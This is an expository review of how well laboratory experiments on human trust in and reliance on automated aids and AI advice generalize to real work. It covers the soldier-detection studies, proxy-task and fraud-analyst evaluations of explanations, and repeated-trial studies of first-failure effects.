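# From the laboratory to real work: the external validity of experiments on trust in and reliance on automation

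## What do reliance experiments measure, and what does external validity ask of them?

An automated aid is a system that detects, recommends or acts on a person's behalf, such as an autopilot, a collision alarm, software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, or a chatbot that suggests an answer. Most aids are usually right but sometimes wrong, so the person has to decide when to rely on them. Since the late 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have run experiments on that decision. Participants usually do a simulated task with an imperfect aid, while the experimenter records what they do and asks how much they trust the aid. External validity concerns whether the results also hold for people doing real work, such as ships' officers or radiologists.

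In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in as the ship drifted off course. In *Trust in automation*, a review whose definitions researchers still use, Lee and See (2004) mention the grounding alongside the opposite failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

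### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by being wrong. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, though *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) also catalogues physiological and behavioural measures. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an aid's output or leaving a task to it. An experimenter can measure it directly, as the share of recommendations a participant accepts or the number of minutes the automation runs.

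For alarms, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) divides reliance in the broad sense into compliance, which is agreeing with an alarm when it sounds, and reliance in a narrower sense, which is agreeing with the aid when it stays silent. The distinction is useful because false alarms reduce compliance, while missed events make people less willing to treat silence as an all-clear.

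Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for getting reliance wrong. Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Counting how often people agree with an aid does not measure either. Suppose an aid gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 90 of them correct. One participant accepts the 90 correct ones, overrules the 10 errors and gets all 100 answers right. Another accepts 80 of the correct ones and all 10 errors, and gets 80 right. Both agreed with the aid 90 times. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026) excluded experiments that measured only agreement or switching from their review of AI advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They kept those that measured whether people could tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

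It can be hard to say when someone "should" rely on an aid. If the aid is right nine times in ten and the person has no independent way of judging the cases, they can do no better than accept everything it recommends. This policy is sensible even though it leads to some errors, and it seems harsh to call those errors misuse.

The same difficulty affects complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant. An operator who checks exactly as often as the failure rate justifies will still miss some failures, so a miss does not prove complacency. Automation bias is a fault in decision making, in which a person uses the aid's output as a shortcut instead of searching for information themselves. A ship's officer who seldom looks at the navigation display is complacent if the system fails often enough to warrant more checks. An officer who reads the position off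 the display and never takes a bearing on a lighthouse shows automation bias. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed a single account of both in terms of attention.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and what the aid can do. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an aid's reliability (the share of its outputs that are correct) rises from 60 to 95 per cent and a person's trust barely changes, resolution is poor, even if trust was well calibrated at one of those levels.

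Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Talk of calibrating trust assumes that reliance will follow trust, but it may not. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Another may doubt it and use it anyway because other jobs are waiting. Self-confidence also matters, since people in Patton's experiments used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves.

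Patton also gathered the correlations that earlier studies had reported between participants' trust ratings and their reliance. The weighted average was .15, so trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, the latter from a study of six people. Trust was somewhat better at predicting how often people looked at the automation. The correlation averaged −.31 in the eye-movement studies, with those who trusted more looking less. All these correlations compare one person with another, so they don't show whether an individual operator relies more as their trust grows.

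Experiments that change the aid's reliability bear on that second question, but their results conflict. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found that, across such experiments, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, by contrast, participants' reliance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, while their trust ratings did not change. The correlation is also not always weak. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports correlations of .59 and .67 between trust and compliance in two groups doing a manoeuvring task.

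Professional operators can also show a gap between trust and reliance. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. Trust ratings did not predict how long the aviators left the automation on. They handed over tracking and resource management more readily than the other two tasks, and accepted the system's prompts more often when their workload was high. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of trust, but the effects of task and workload were large enough to detect.

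With AI advice, trust and reliance can even go in opposite directions. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, largely because it was socially easier to approach. This finding comes from interviews and from students thinking aloud, so it is better evidence of one reason trust and reliance differ than of how often they do.

Part of the problem may be the questionnaires. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, concluded that trust scales measure two different constructs. The experiments may also contribute. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust can mediate the effect of an aid's errors on behaviour only if the operator has a salient choice and runs some risk by depending on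 the aid. Many laboratory tasks involve no risk. If Chancey and Handley are right, we should expect a weak link between trust and reliance in such tasks, and finding one is poor evidence that the link is weak in a cockpit.

### What external validity covers

Suppose an experimenter randomly gives some students an explanation with each piece of advice, and those students accept more wrong advice than the others. Internal validity is the degree to which the explanations caused that difference in that experiment, and it is secured mainly by random assignment. External validity is the extent to which the finding holds for other people, settings, versions of the treatment and outcomes. This list goes back to the methodologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley in 1963, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI nearly unchanged.

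Critics first question whether the participants represent the people who use automation at work. Of the 22 experiments on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Statistical reweighting can adjust for the make-up of a sample, but only on characteristics that the researchers measured and that the sample contains, so it cannot make a sample of undergraduates represent ship's officers.

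The setting includes everything around the task, such as colleagues, the employer's rules, fatigue and the consequences of a mistake. The treatment is the aid, including how it behaves and presents its output. Seven of those 22 experiments used a simulated AI system, so the experimenter could choose where it made errors. The *Principles and Guidelines* stress that developers change real systems quickly, so a result from one version of a model may not transfer to the next.

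Differences between outcomes are easy to overlook. A display may raise trust ratings without changing how much people rely on the automation. Accepting advice, checking it and having an accident are also different outcomes, and experimenters can seldom observe accidents. Field data have other gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations with chatbots contain what users typed next but little about their beliefs or later decisions.

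External validity depends on both the finding and the target to which it is generalized. A result might hold for trainees in their first week but not for officers with twenty years at sea, so calling an experiment "externally valid" without naming a target means very little.

Fidelity, by contrast, is a property of the apparatus. It is how closely a simulation matches the real task, in appearance (physical fidelity) or in the demands it makes (functional fidelity). A replica of a ship's bridge with every switch in place has high physical fidelity, but its functional fidelity for keeping watch is low if a failure arrives every ten minutes and the crew know it will. A plain screen that requires hours of uneventful monitoring might have higher functional fidelity. More fidelity is not always worth having, and it is hard to know which features are necessary. A chapter on training from the National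 Academies in the United States notes that simulating unnecessary features wastes resources, while leaving out necessary ones makes the training inadequate.

Berkowitz and Donnerstein argued in *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) that how well experiments on aggression generalize depends more on the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions than on whether the laboratory looks like ordinary life. In a reliance experiment, a participant who sees a missed alarm as a lost point in a game is doing something different from one who sees it as a danger to a crew, even if their screens look the same.

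The psychologist Egon Brunswik observed that researchers carefully sample people from a population but then invent the situations they put them in. His representative design requires them to sample situations too, from the environment to which they want to generalize, so that cues occur together as often as they do there. An experimenter studying a software aid for reading X-rays would then use a sample of a clinic's actual cases, in which tumours are rare and the reader and the software tend to fail on the same hard cases. Experimenters usually break such links on purpose by distributing the aid's errors at random over easy and hard cases. This makes for a cleaner comparison, but it may give participants chances to catch errors that a real reader would seldom get.

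Resemblance to the real setting also doesn't show whether a result holds for other people. In research on crowds, *The notion of validity in experimental crowd dynamics* (2021) treats likeness to a real evacuation and reproducibility in other populations as separate dimensions. An experiment could copy a stadium exit perfectly and still produce results that hold only for fit young volunteers.

### Direction, ranking and size

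A finding can "hold" elsewhere in several senses. *Validity*, a text on trial design, notes that some people require only that the causal connection recur, while others require that its size recur too. An invented example shows how these senses differ. Participants in a laboratory use three versions of an aid and miss some of its failures with each. Officers on two ships then use the same three versions.

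| Failures missed | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| First ship | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Second ship | 1% | 5% | 4% |

Replacing A with C makes people miss more on both ships, as it does in the laboratory, so the direction of the effect carries over. The ranking of all three versions carries over only to the first ship, because on the second B is worse than C. The size of the effect, measured as a difference, carries over to neither ship, because replacing A with C raises the miss rate by 30 percentage points in the laboratory and by 3 at sea. Measured as a ratio, it carries over to both, because the change quadruples misses in all three settings. A statement that an effect "replicated in size" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

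Researchers who compare simulators with real vehicles distinguish relative from absolute validity. A simulator has relative validity if it reproduces the direction of effects and the ranking of conditions, and absolute validity if it also reproduces the values measured in real vehicles. Absolute validity is stricter than getting the size of an effect right. If everyone drives 10 km/h faster in a simulator than on the road, every measured speed is wrong, but the difference between drivers with and without a warning system may still be exactly right.

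The economist Charles Manski proposed a stricter standard. His definition, quoted in *External Validity* (2015), requires the whole distribution of outcomes in the treated group to match what an actual programme would produce. This matters for automation because two groups of operators can have the same average response time to an alarm while one of them includes a few people who respond far too late, and those few are the ones who have the accidents.

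How much of an experiment's result must hold in real work depends on the decision being made. A designer choosing between two displays needs to know only which is better, so relative validity is enough. A regulator deciding whether an officer can safely stand watch alone on an automated bridge needs to know how often that officer will miss a failure, which relative validity alone does not establish.

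### Testing a theory and predicting a workplace

The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that some experiments do not need external validity. In his view, critics who fault a study for its artificial setting or unrepresentative sample often mistake its purpose. Many experimenters are testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, not trying to predict what happens outside it. Other experiments show what can happen, even if it rarely does, which may also be worth knowing.

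Research on automation often serves both purposes, testing a theory and showing that something can happen. Suppose a theory holds that people miss an aid's failures because other work competes for their attention. Adding a second task should then increase misses. A student at a desktop computer can test this prediction as well as a pilot can, provided the theory is meant to cover both. If misses do not increase, the result counts against the theory, even though the desk is unlike a cockpit. The claim that people can accept an aid's wrong answer with contrary evidence on the screen in front of them is only about what can happen, so one sound demonstration is enough to establish it.

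Mook added that artificiality can sometimes strengthen a generalization. If rested participants in a quiet room miss an aid's failures even after being warned to expect them, a tired officer who expects none is unlikely to do better. The argument works only when all the artificial features make the effect less likely. Most reliance experiments have low stakes and inexperienced participants, which may well make it more likely.

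Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, agreed that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test theory. The main concern is then construct validity, meaning that the manipulation and the measure capture the concepts in the theory. A trust questionnaire does not test a theory about reliance, even if real pilots fill it in on a real flight deck, because it measures trust rather than reliance.

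Mook's defence no longer applies once somebody uses the result to choose an alarm, write a training course or estimate a risk. The warnings of Alphonse Chapanis, an early and influential figure in human factors, then become relevant. He argued that an experiment includes only a few of the many variables that affect behaviour at work, and that the omitted ones may cancel or even reverse its result. Variables also change when they are brought into the laboratory, where "workload" becomes a tracking task with a joystick. Tight control lets experimenters detect effects too small to matter in practice, and experimenters tend to choose outcomes because they are easy to measure. All these objections apply to the soldier-detection experiments, in which students search pictures for a camouflaged soldier with a computer's help, if somebody uses them to predict how often infantry will overrule a sensor.

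The chance of a reversal is the most damaging point, because people tend to assume that at least the direction of an effect will hold. Chapanis did not dismiss laboratory work, and his advice in *Some Generalizations about Generalization* depends on the study's purpose. To predict behaviour in one specific application, he recommends making the study as similar as possible to the real situation. For findings that hold across many situations, he recommends building variety into the study and repeating earlier studies with different people, variables and procedures. These aims can conflict. A study that closely copies one tanker's bridge may be very useful to that tanker's owner but of almost no use to a hospital pharmacist.

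## What does a typical experiment look like, and how does it differ from real work?

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) compared two sets of soldier-detection experiments. Although the procedures were similar, students seemed to rely on the computer too much in one set and too little in the other.

### The soldier-detection task

Students saw about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second, or about two and a half minutes in total. About half the slides showed one soldier, sometimes easy to spot and sometimes well hidden. The researchers told them that a computer routine had scanned each photograph for contrasts that might indicate a human being. This "contrast detector" displayed either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. On the next screen,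 the students said at their own pace whether a soldier had been there and how confident they were. They knew the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group.

The subject matter and participants are typical of the field. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) report in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* that 31 of the 127 studies of trust in automation reviewed by Hoff and Bashir in 2015 used combat identification aids, more than any other kind of automation. They also note that researchers who meant their findings to apply to soldiers, including Dzindolet, often tested college students for convenience.

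### What the two error rates can show

To separate misuse from disuse, Dzindolet and colleagues sorted the slides by whether the detector had been right. They measured misuse as p(error | aid wrong), the probability that a student answered incorrectly when the detector was wrong, and disuse as p(error | aid right). Misuse came to .27 and disuse to .13. The pattern held at all three levels of reliability, and they concluded that people who see an aid's answer before deciding are more likely to misuse it than to disuse it. (Strictly, each figure is one minus the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve, a signal-detection measure on which 0 is perfect and .5 is guessing. Treating them as plain shares of wrong answers is a simplification, but it makes the logic easier to follow.)

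The two numbers cannot support that conclusion on their own, because students also make mistakes without help. Take an invented student who would get 15 per cent of the slides wrong unaided. This student copies the detector on 14 per cent of slides, picked without regard to whether it is right, and ignores it on the other 86 per cent:

p(error | aid wrong) = 0.86 × 0.15 + 0.14 ≈ .27

p(error | aid right) = 0.86 × 0.15 ≈ .13

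These rates match the reported figures, yet the student ignores the aid on about six slides in seven. The gap between the two rates is the share of slides on which the student copies the aid. Anyone who gives the aid any weight will therefore show more "misuse" than "disuse", and only someone who deliberately contradicted it would show the opposite. If the detector also tends to fail on slides that people find hard, even a student who ignores it will make more errors when it is wrong than when it is right.

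So the comparison is good evidence that the students gave the detector some weight. Whether they gave it too much depends on how reliable it was. The table below applies the two reported rates to 200 slides at each level of reliability, assuming the rates were the same in all three groups.

| Detector's reliability | Errors if a student accepted every verdict | Student's errors when detector was wrong | Student's errors when detector was right | Student's total errors |
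|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 21.6 | 15.6 | 37.2 |
| 75% | 50 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 |
| 90% | 20 | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 |

With the 60 per cent detector, students would have done far better than the aid, and most of their errors would have come from agreeing with it. With the 90 per cent detector, they would have made more than four times as many errors by overruling it when it was right as by following it when it was wrong, and would have done better to follow it every time. Overruling it that often is disuse in the ordinary sense, although it counts as a tendency to misuse when the rates are compared.

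An unaided group provides part of the standard needed to judge whether people rely on an aid too much or too little. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, for example, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would pass too close to each other, either unaided or with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. A researcher also needs some idea of how well a person could have used the aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley tested people with and without an aid and compared their performance with models of how someone might combine the aid's judgement with their own, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient.

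### How the order of events reversed the finding

In the other set of experiments, from 1999, students looked at each slide, gave their answer and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's answer. After 200 slides, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The researchers then offered cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten randomly drawn slides, and each student chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Even among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own. In a related experiment by Moes and others, 67 per cent ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had. Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe reported the same bias towards self-reliance in 2002, after three experiments with nearly 275 students.

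Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the reversal to automation bias. Students can use the detector's verdict as a shortcut if they see it first, but they have no use for a shortcut once they have answered. They cite an experiment with professionals that fits this account, in which pilots who received an aid's poor flight plan explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994).

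The two sets of experiments also differed in how they measured reliance, and Dzindolet and colleagues call their evidence indirect. In one set, students could use the detector on some slides and ignore it on others, and the researchers inferred misuse from their errors. In the other, students made a single choice covering all ten slides, and the researchers read disuse directly from that choice. The invented student who copies the detector on 14 per cent of slides would count as a misuser under the first procedure. Under the second, the same student might well choose their own answers over the detector's, and would then count as a disuser if the detector was the better of the two. The finding could therefore reverse even if the student's view of the aid stayed the same.

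It is also unclear what kind of mistake the 81 per cent were making. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes appraisal errors, in which people misjudge how useful the aid or their own effort is, from action errors, in which they knowingly pick the worse option. Students who had just seen the error counts were less likely to misjudge them, which suggests action errors, though some may have expected to improve. When the researchers asked for reasons in one of the experiments, 23 per cent wrote that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves.

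In most experiments on AI advice, people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Researchers need the first answer as a baseline to count how often someone gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, or keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong. However, the two popular measures built on this design leave out cases in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. These cases may matter most at work, where the same things tend to be hard for both people and software.

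Having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation also changes their behaviour. According to *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), Green and Chen found that people working with an algorithm performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision first. Other researchers test the same step as a remedy for over-reliance. An experiment that uses it only for measurement may therefore underestimate how much people would rely on the AI in workplaces that don't require it, and few workplaces require operators to commit to an answer before an alarm can sound.

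Asking participants to state a preference before they receive advice can also make a comparison harder to interpret. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person stated a preference first, while the control group decided directly. Neither kind of advice changed what people decided, but any difference from the control group would have combined the effect of the advice with the effect of stating a preference first.

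### The departures from real work

Most reliance experiments share several features that set them apart from real work. Each feature could bias the results, and most could arguably bias them in either direction.

| Feature of the experiment | Why it could raise reliance | Why it could lower reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants are novices | They have little skill to fall back on | They may overrate the skill they have |
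| The session is short | They have no time to learn where the aid fails | They have no time to get used to it and stop checking |
| The aid fails often | No obvious reason | They expect errors and look out for them |
| Feedback comes promptly | A good aid soon proves itself | Every error is conspicuous |
| There is only one task | No obvious reason | They have attention to spare for checking |
| The stakes are small | Checking is not worth the effort | Insisting on one's own answer costs little |
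| The aid is invented | People assume that the experimenter's aid works | Its errors may look sillier than a real aid's |
| Use is all or nothing | Choosing the aid means accepting its errors too | Choosing oneself means giving up all its help |

The direction of the effect is clearest for frequent failures. Even the best detector at Fort Sill was wrong on one slide in ten. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory test with an imperfect aid, and each failure changed their trust more than each success did. A run of trials with frequent failures should therefore keep trust lower than a long quiet period at work would. Reliance, however, does not always follow trust.

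Invented aids let the experimenter control what participants believe about them, which can matter as much as what the aids do. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, Spain (2009) had 115 people search simulated radar images for hidden targets with advice from a system described as either an expert or a novice. Those with the "expert" were more likely to report targets that were not there. Operators at work also hear about a system's quality from colleagues or the vendor, but they can compare what they hear with months of experience. The study by Pak and colleagues was even further from real use, because participants only read short stories about, for example, a pacemaker that adjusts to its owner's activity, and then rated their trust.

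Researchers often acknowledge the other features in a line near the end of the paper. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a study of trust in experts and the AI they use, notes that its online participants were not patients facing real consequences. Some researchers now compare populations directly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public.

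All-or-nothing use may be less artificial than it looks, because people who are free to mix manual and automatic control may still settle on one. In Lee and Moray's experiments of the early 1990s, participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days and could switch each subsystem between the two modes whenever they liked. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, they rarely switched within a session, even after a failure. However, the coupon choice removes the chance to learn that the aid is good at some slides and poor at others, and to use it accordingly.

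The soldier task is also unusual in that students answered after the picture had disappeared. They could think for as long as they liked but could not look again. A sentry with a sensor, or a radiologist with software that marks up images, can go back to the scene or the image, and automation bias at work consists largely of not bothering to. The Fort Sill students had no chance to check, so their results reflect only how much weight they gave the aid's verdict against a fading memory of the picture.

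Some features in the table raise reliance and others lower it, and the entries can't be added up to find the net effect. Mook's defence of artificial settings therefore does not apply to reliance experiments as a whole. It may still apply to a particular finding, such as people failing to check an aid even when checking is easy, but the soldier experiments cannot provide evidence for that finding because their participants had no way to check the aid.

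### How common these features are in AI studies

Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments published from 2018 to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance. Their review gives an idea of how far newer work on AI advice has moved from this pattern.

| Feature | Experiments, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Novice participants | 20 |
| Participants answered before seeing the AI's advice | 20 |
| Simulated AI | 7 |
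| Measured over-reliance as such | 13 |
| Measured under-reliance as such | 8 |

The samples are large, averaging about 309 people. In 45 per cent of the experiments, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. About half of the papers acknowledge such limitations. Most experiments also involve one-off interactions in which participants accept or reject an answer that is plainly right or wrong, quite unlike asking a chatbot to draft a report.

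The last two rows matter for any overall verdict on this literature, because over-reliance will look like the larger problem if more researchers measure it. The review is also small and selective, so its percentages do not describe all research on AI advice.

### Proxy tasks

Some experiments on AI differ from real work in a more basic way because they replace the job the AI is meant to support with a proxy task that is easier to score. Participants usually see an explanation of how the AI works and then predict its output. By 2020 this was a common way to evaluate explanations. Researchers assumed that explanations that helped people predict an AI's output would also help them work with the AI.

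Buçinca and colleagues tested the assumption with photographs of meals. A simulated AI, correct 75 per cent of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on the plate. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 online participants predicted the AI's decision. In what the researchers call the actual task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

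Participants' preferences reversed between the two tasks. Among those predicting the AI, 62 per cent preferred the version that showed similar plates, and they also trusted it more. Among those making the decision, 63 per cent preferred the version that listed ingredients, and they trusted that one more. But when the AI was wrong, those making the decision got 63 per cent of answers right with similar plates and only 48 per cent with ingredient lists, so they did worse with the explanations they preferred. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect the tasks differ in the effort they require, because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI but can skip it when making a decision. Eleven people who did the actual task while thinking aloud tended to prefer the similar plates, as in the proxy task, presumably because talking made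 them pay attention to the explanations.

The "actual" task was still a quiz for crowd workers with an invented AI. Participants without the AI got 46 per cent right, which is no better than tossing a coin, so they had little knowledge to judge its advice with. Those who saw explanations got 74 per cent right, and would have got 75 per cent by accepting every recommendation.

Later work tested the same question with professionals and found that a real task does not guarantee a realistic result either. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested explanations on fraud analysts, who reviewed card payments that were hard for an online retailer's risk model to classify. The analysts were faster but much less accurate with the model's risk score than with the transaction data alone. Adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy, which seemed to support using them.

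Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, then reran the study with the same three analysts but new transactions. The earlier experimenters had balanced their sample so that half the transactions were fraudulent, but the new sample kept the true share of 15 per cent. Analysts could also pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers measured lost revenue instead of accuracy, counting a missed fraud as three times the transaction's value and a wrongly blocked sale as 0.8 times.

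The conclusions changed. The risk score now raised accuracy from 76.6 to 82.2 per cent and cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds, though lost revenue hardly changed. Explanations improved neither accuracy nor revenue, and they made the analysts slower and more confident. Explanations built from randomly chosen features did about as well as real ones, even though the analysts rated the information as worse. Accuracy is also a poor measure for this job at the true fraud rate, because somebody who approved every transaction would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

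The study had only three analysts, so it is weak evidence about fraud analysts in general. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the explanations last, so practice may have affected the comparisons. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, we can't tell which change overturned the earlier result. The study is still striking because the findings depended on the mix of cases, the options available and how performance was measured, even though the people, the employer and the kind of decision stayed the same.

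Such studies are hard to arrange. Members of the project recalled on AIhub that the analysts had to take time away from their regular work. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used machine-learning models in place of the analysts, and the results closely matched those of Amarasinghe and colleagues. This kind of simulation can test whether an explanation contains information that would improve a decision. It is less suited to finding out what people do with the explanation. For example, the real analysts spent 6 to 16 seconds longer on each transaction when they had an explanation to read.

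## What do repeated trials add, and why do they make failures too common?

The Fort Sill students who chose between their own answers and the detector's made that choice only once. If they had faced the same choice every day for a month, some might have tried the detector, done well and kept using it. Others might have seen it make several errors in a row and gone back to their own judgement. Researchers have to let people use an aid many times to see how they learn about it, form habits in using it, and lose or regain trust in it. They also need the aid to fail often enough to measure how people respond. In a session of an hour or two, that requires far more failures than a good aid would produce in the same time at work.

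### How trust and reliance change with use

The best-known early attempt is Lee and Moray's simulated orange juice pasteurization plant, whose operators rarely switched between manual and automatic control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with it. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials. A questionnaire at the end of the session would not have shown this, and *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* notes that most studies measure trust that way. In the second, a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The third produced similar results with different faults, and in the fourth, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust.

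Those percentages are much higher than the 2 per cent implied by the correlations Patton gathered. But Patton's figure describes differences between people, whereas Lee's model describes changes in the same people from trial to trial, which only an experiment with repeated trials can measure. The model may also make trust look more important than it was, because time-series models of this kind usually include what the operator did on the previous trial. If people seldom switch modes, the previous setting predicts the next one well, even if trust has little to do with it.

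In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a task that resembles control-room work. Engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which could malfunction in nine ways. When it did, an alarm came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Before ordering a repair, students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. They had already learned to do the whole job by hand, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

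In the second of two experiments, 44 of the 88 students worked with the aid for four half-hour blocks. For half of these 44, the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. For the other half, it also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. That early error cut trust sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it. Even then, trust ratings stayed below those of the group that had seen no early error.

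Students who had seen the early error checked more thoroughly, opening 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent in the other group. This difference lasted for the full two hours, even as their trust was recovering. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that the effect of the error was wearing off.

That was a single lapse by an otherwise good aid. Trust may be harder to build when an aid starts badly and improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with recommendations from an aid whose reliability changed. Trust started high and declined when reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent, but it also declined when reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent. Trust grew only in a second experiment,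 in which reliability rose from 70 to 100 per cent.

*Most people don't trust automation*, by one of the study's authors, explains that participants received no direct feedback on performance. They could tell that the aid was getting better only by assessing its recommendations themselves, so the result doesn't prove that people never forgive a bad start. The aid was also far worse than most used in workplaces. If its reliability rose at a steady rate from 50 per cent, it made about 75 errors in 300 trials. *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* reports a similar after-effect when people classified ships with an aid's help. Participants misjudged its reliability at first, and a period of poor performance lowered their later estimates.

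Habits can form within minutes. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 university students 100 ten-second trials. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while looking for human figures in four photographs, but they could see only one of the two displays at a time. An aid reported "danger" or "safe" and was right on 80 trials. The students saw how they had done after each trial.

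Students followed 29 per cent of the aid's alarms without opening the photographs over the first 25 trials, and 54 per cent over the last 25. The share of its "no danger" reports that they accepted unchecked rose from 44 to 65 per cent. An experiment that stopped after 25 trials would have shown much less reliance on the aid.

Students also differed in ways the averages don't show. By the end, 20 of the 41 accepted the aid's all-clear without checking more than 90% of the time, up from 8 at the start. About 15 students almost always obeyed alarms without checking, and about as many almost never did. The average was roughly half of alarms obeyed without checking, but hardly anyone behaved that way, so a designer who planned for the average student would misjudge most of the group.

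The growing dependence was not obviously a mistake either. Scores for finding figures barely changed over the session, while scores on the joystick task rose by almost a third. The students had learned that they could give most of their attention to the joystick without losing many points on the photographs. They lost at most five points for a missed figure, and whether an operator should divide attention the same way depends on how serious a miss would be in the operator's own work.

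### The first failure and the ones after it

An aid's first failure surprises the person using it more than later failures do. Researchers call the resulting difference in performance the first-failure effect. According to slides from a NASA lecture, people respond particularly poorly the first time because the failure is "totally unexpected".

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues measured this directly, because all 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 44 students for whom it was the first, 9 accepted it, compared with only 2 of the 44 for whom it was the second. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Six of 22 students accepted the first wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. If a long run of successes steadily made people careless, more students should have accepted the wrong diagnosis after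 20 correct ones than after 5.

Their first experiment shows how a person can check an aid and still miss its error. Of the 56 students, 14 worked without an aid throughout and 42 had one of three aids, which differed in their degree of automation (how much of the work the machine did). One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the aids, while 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly.

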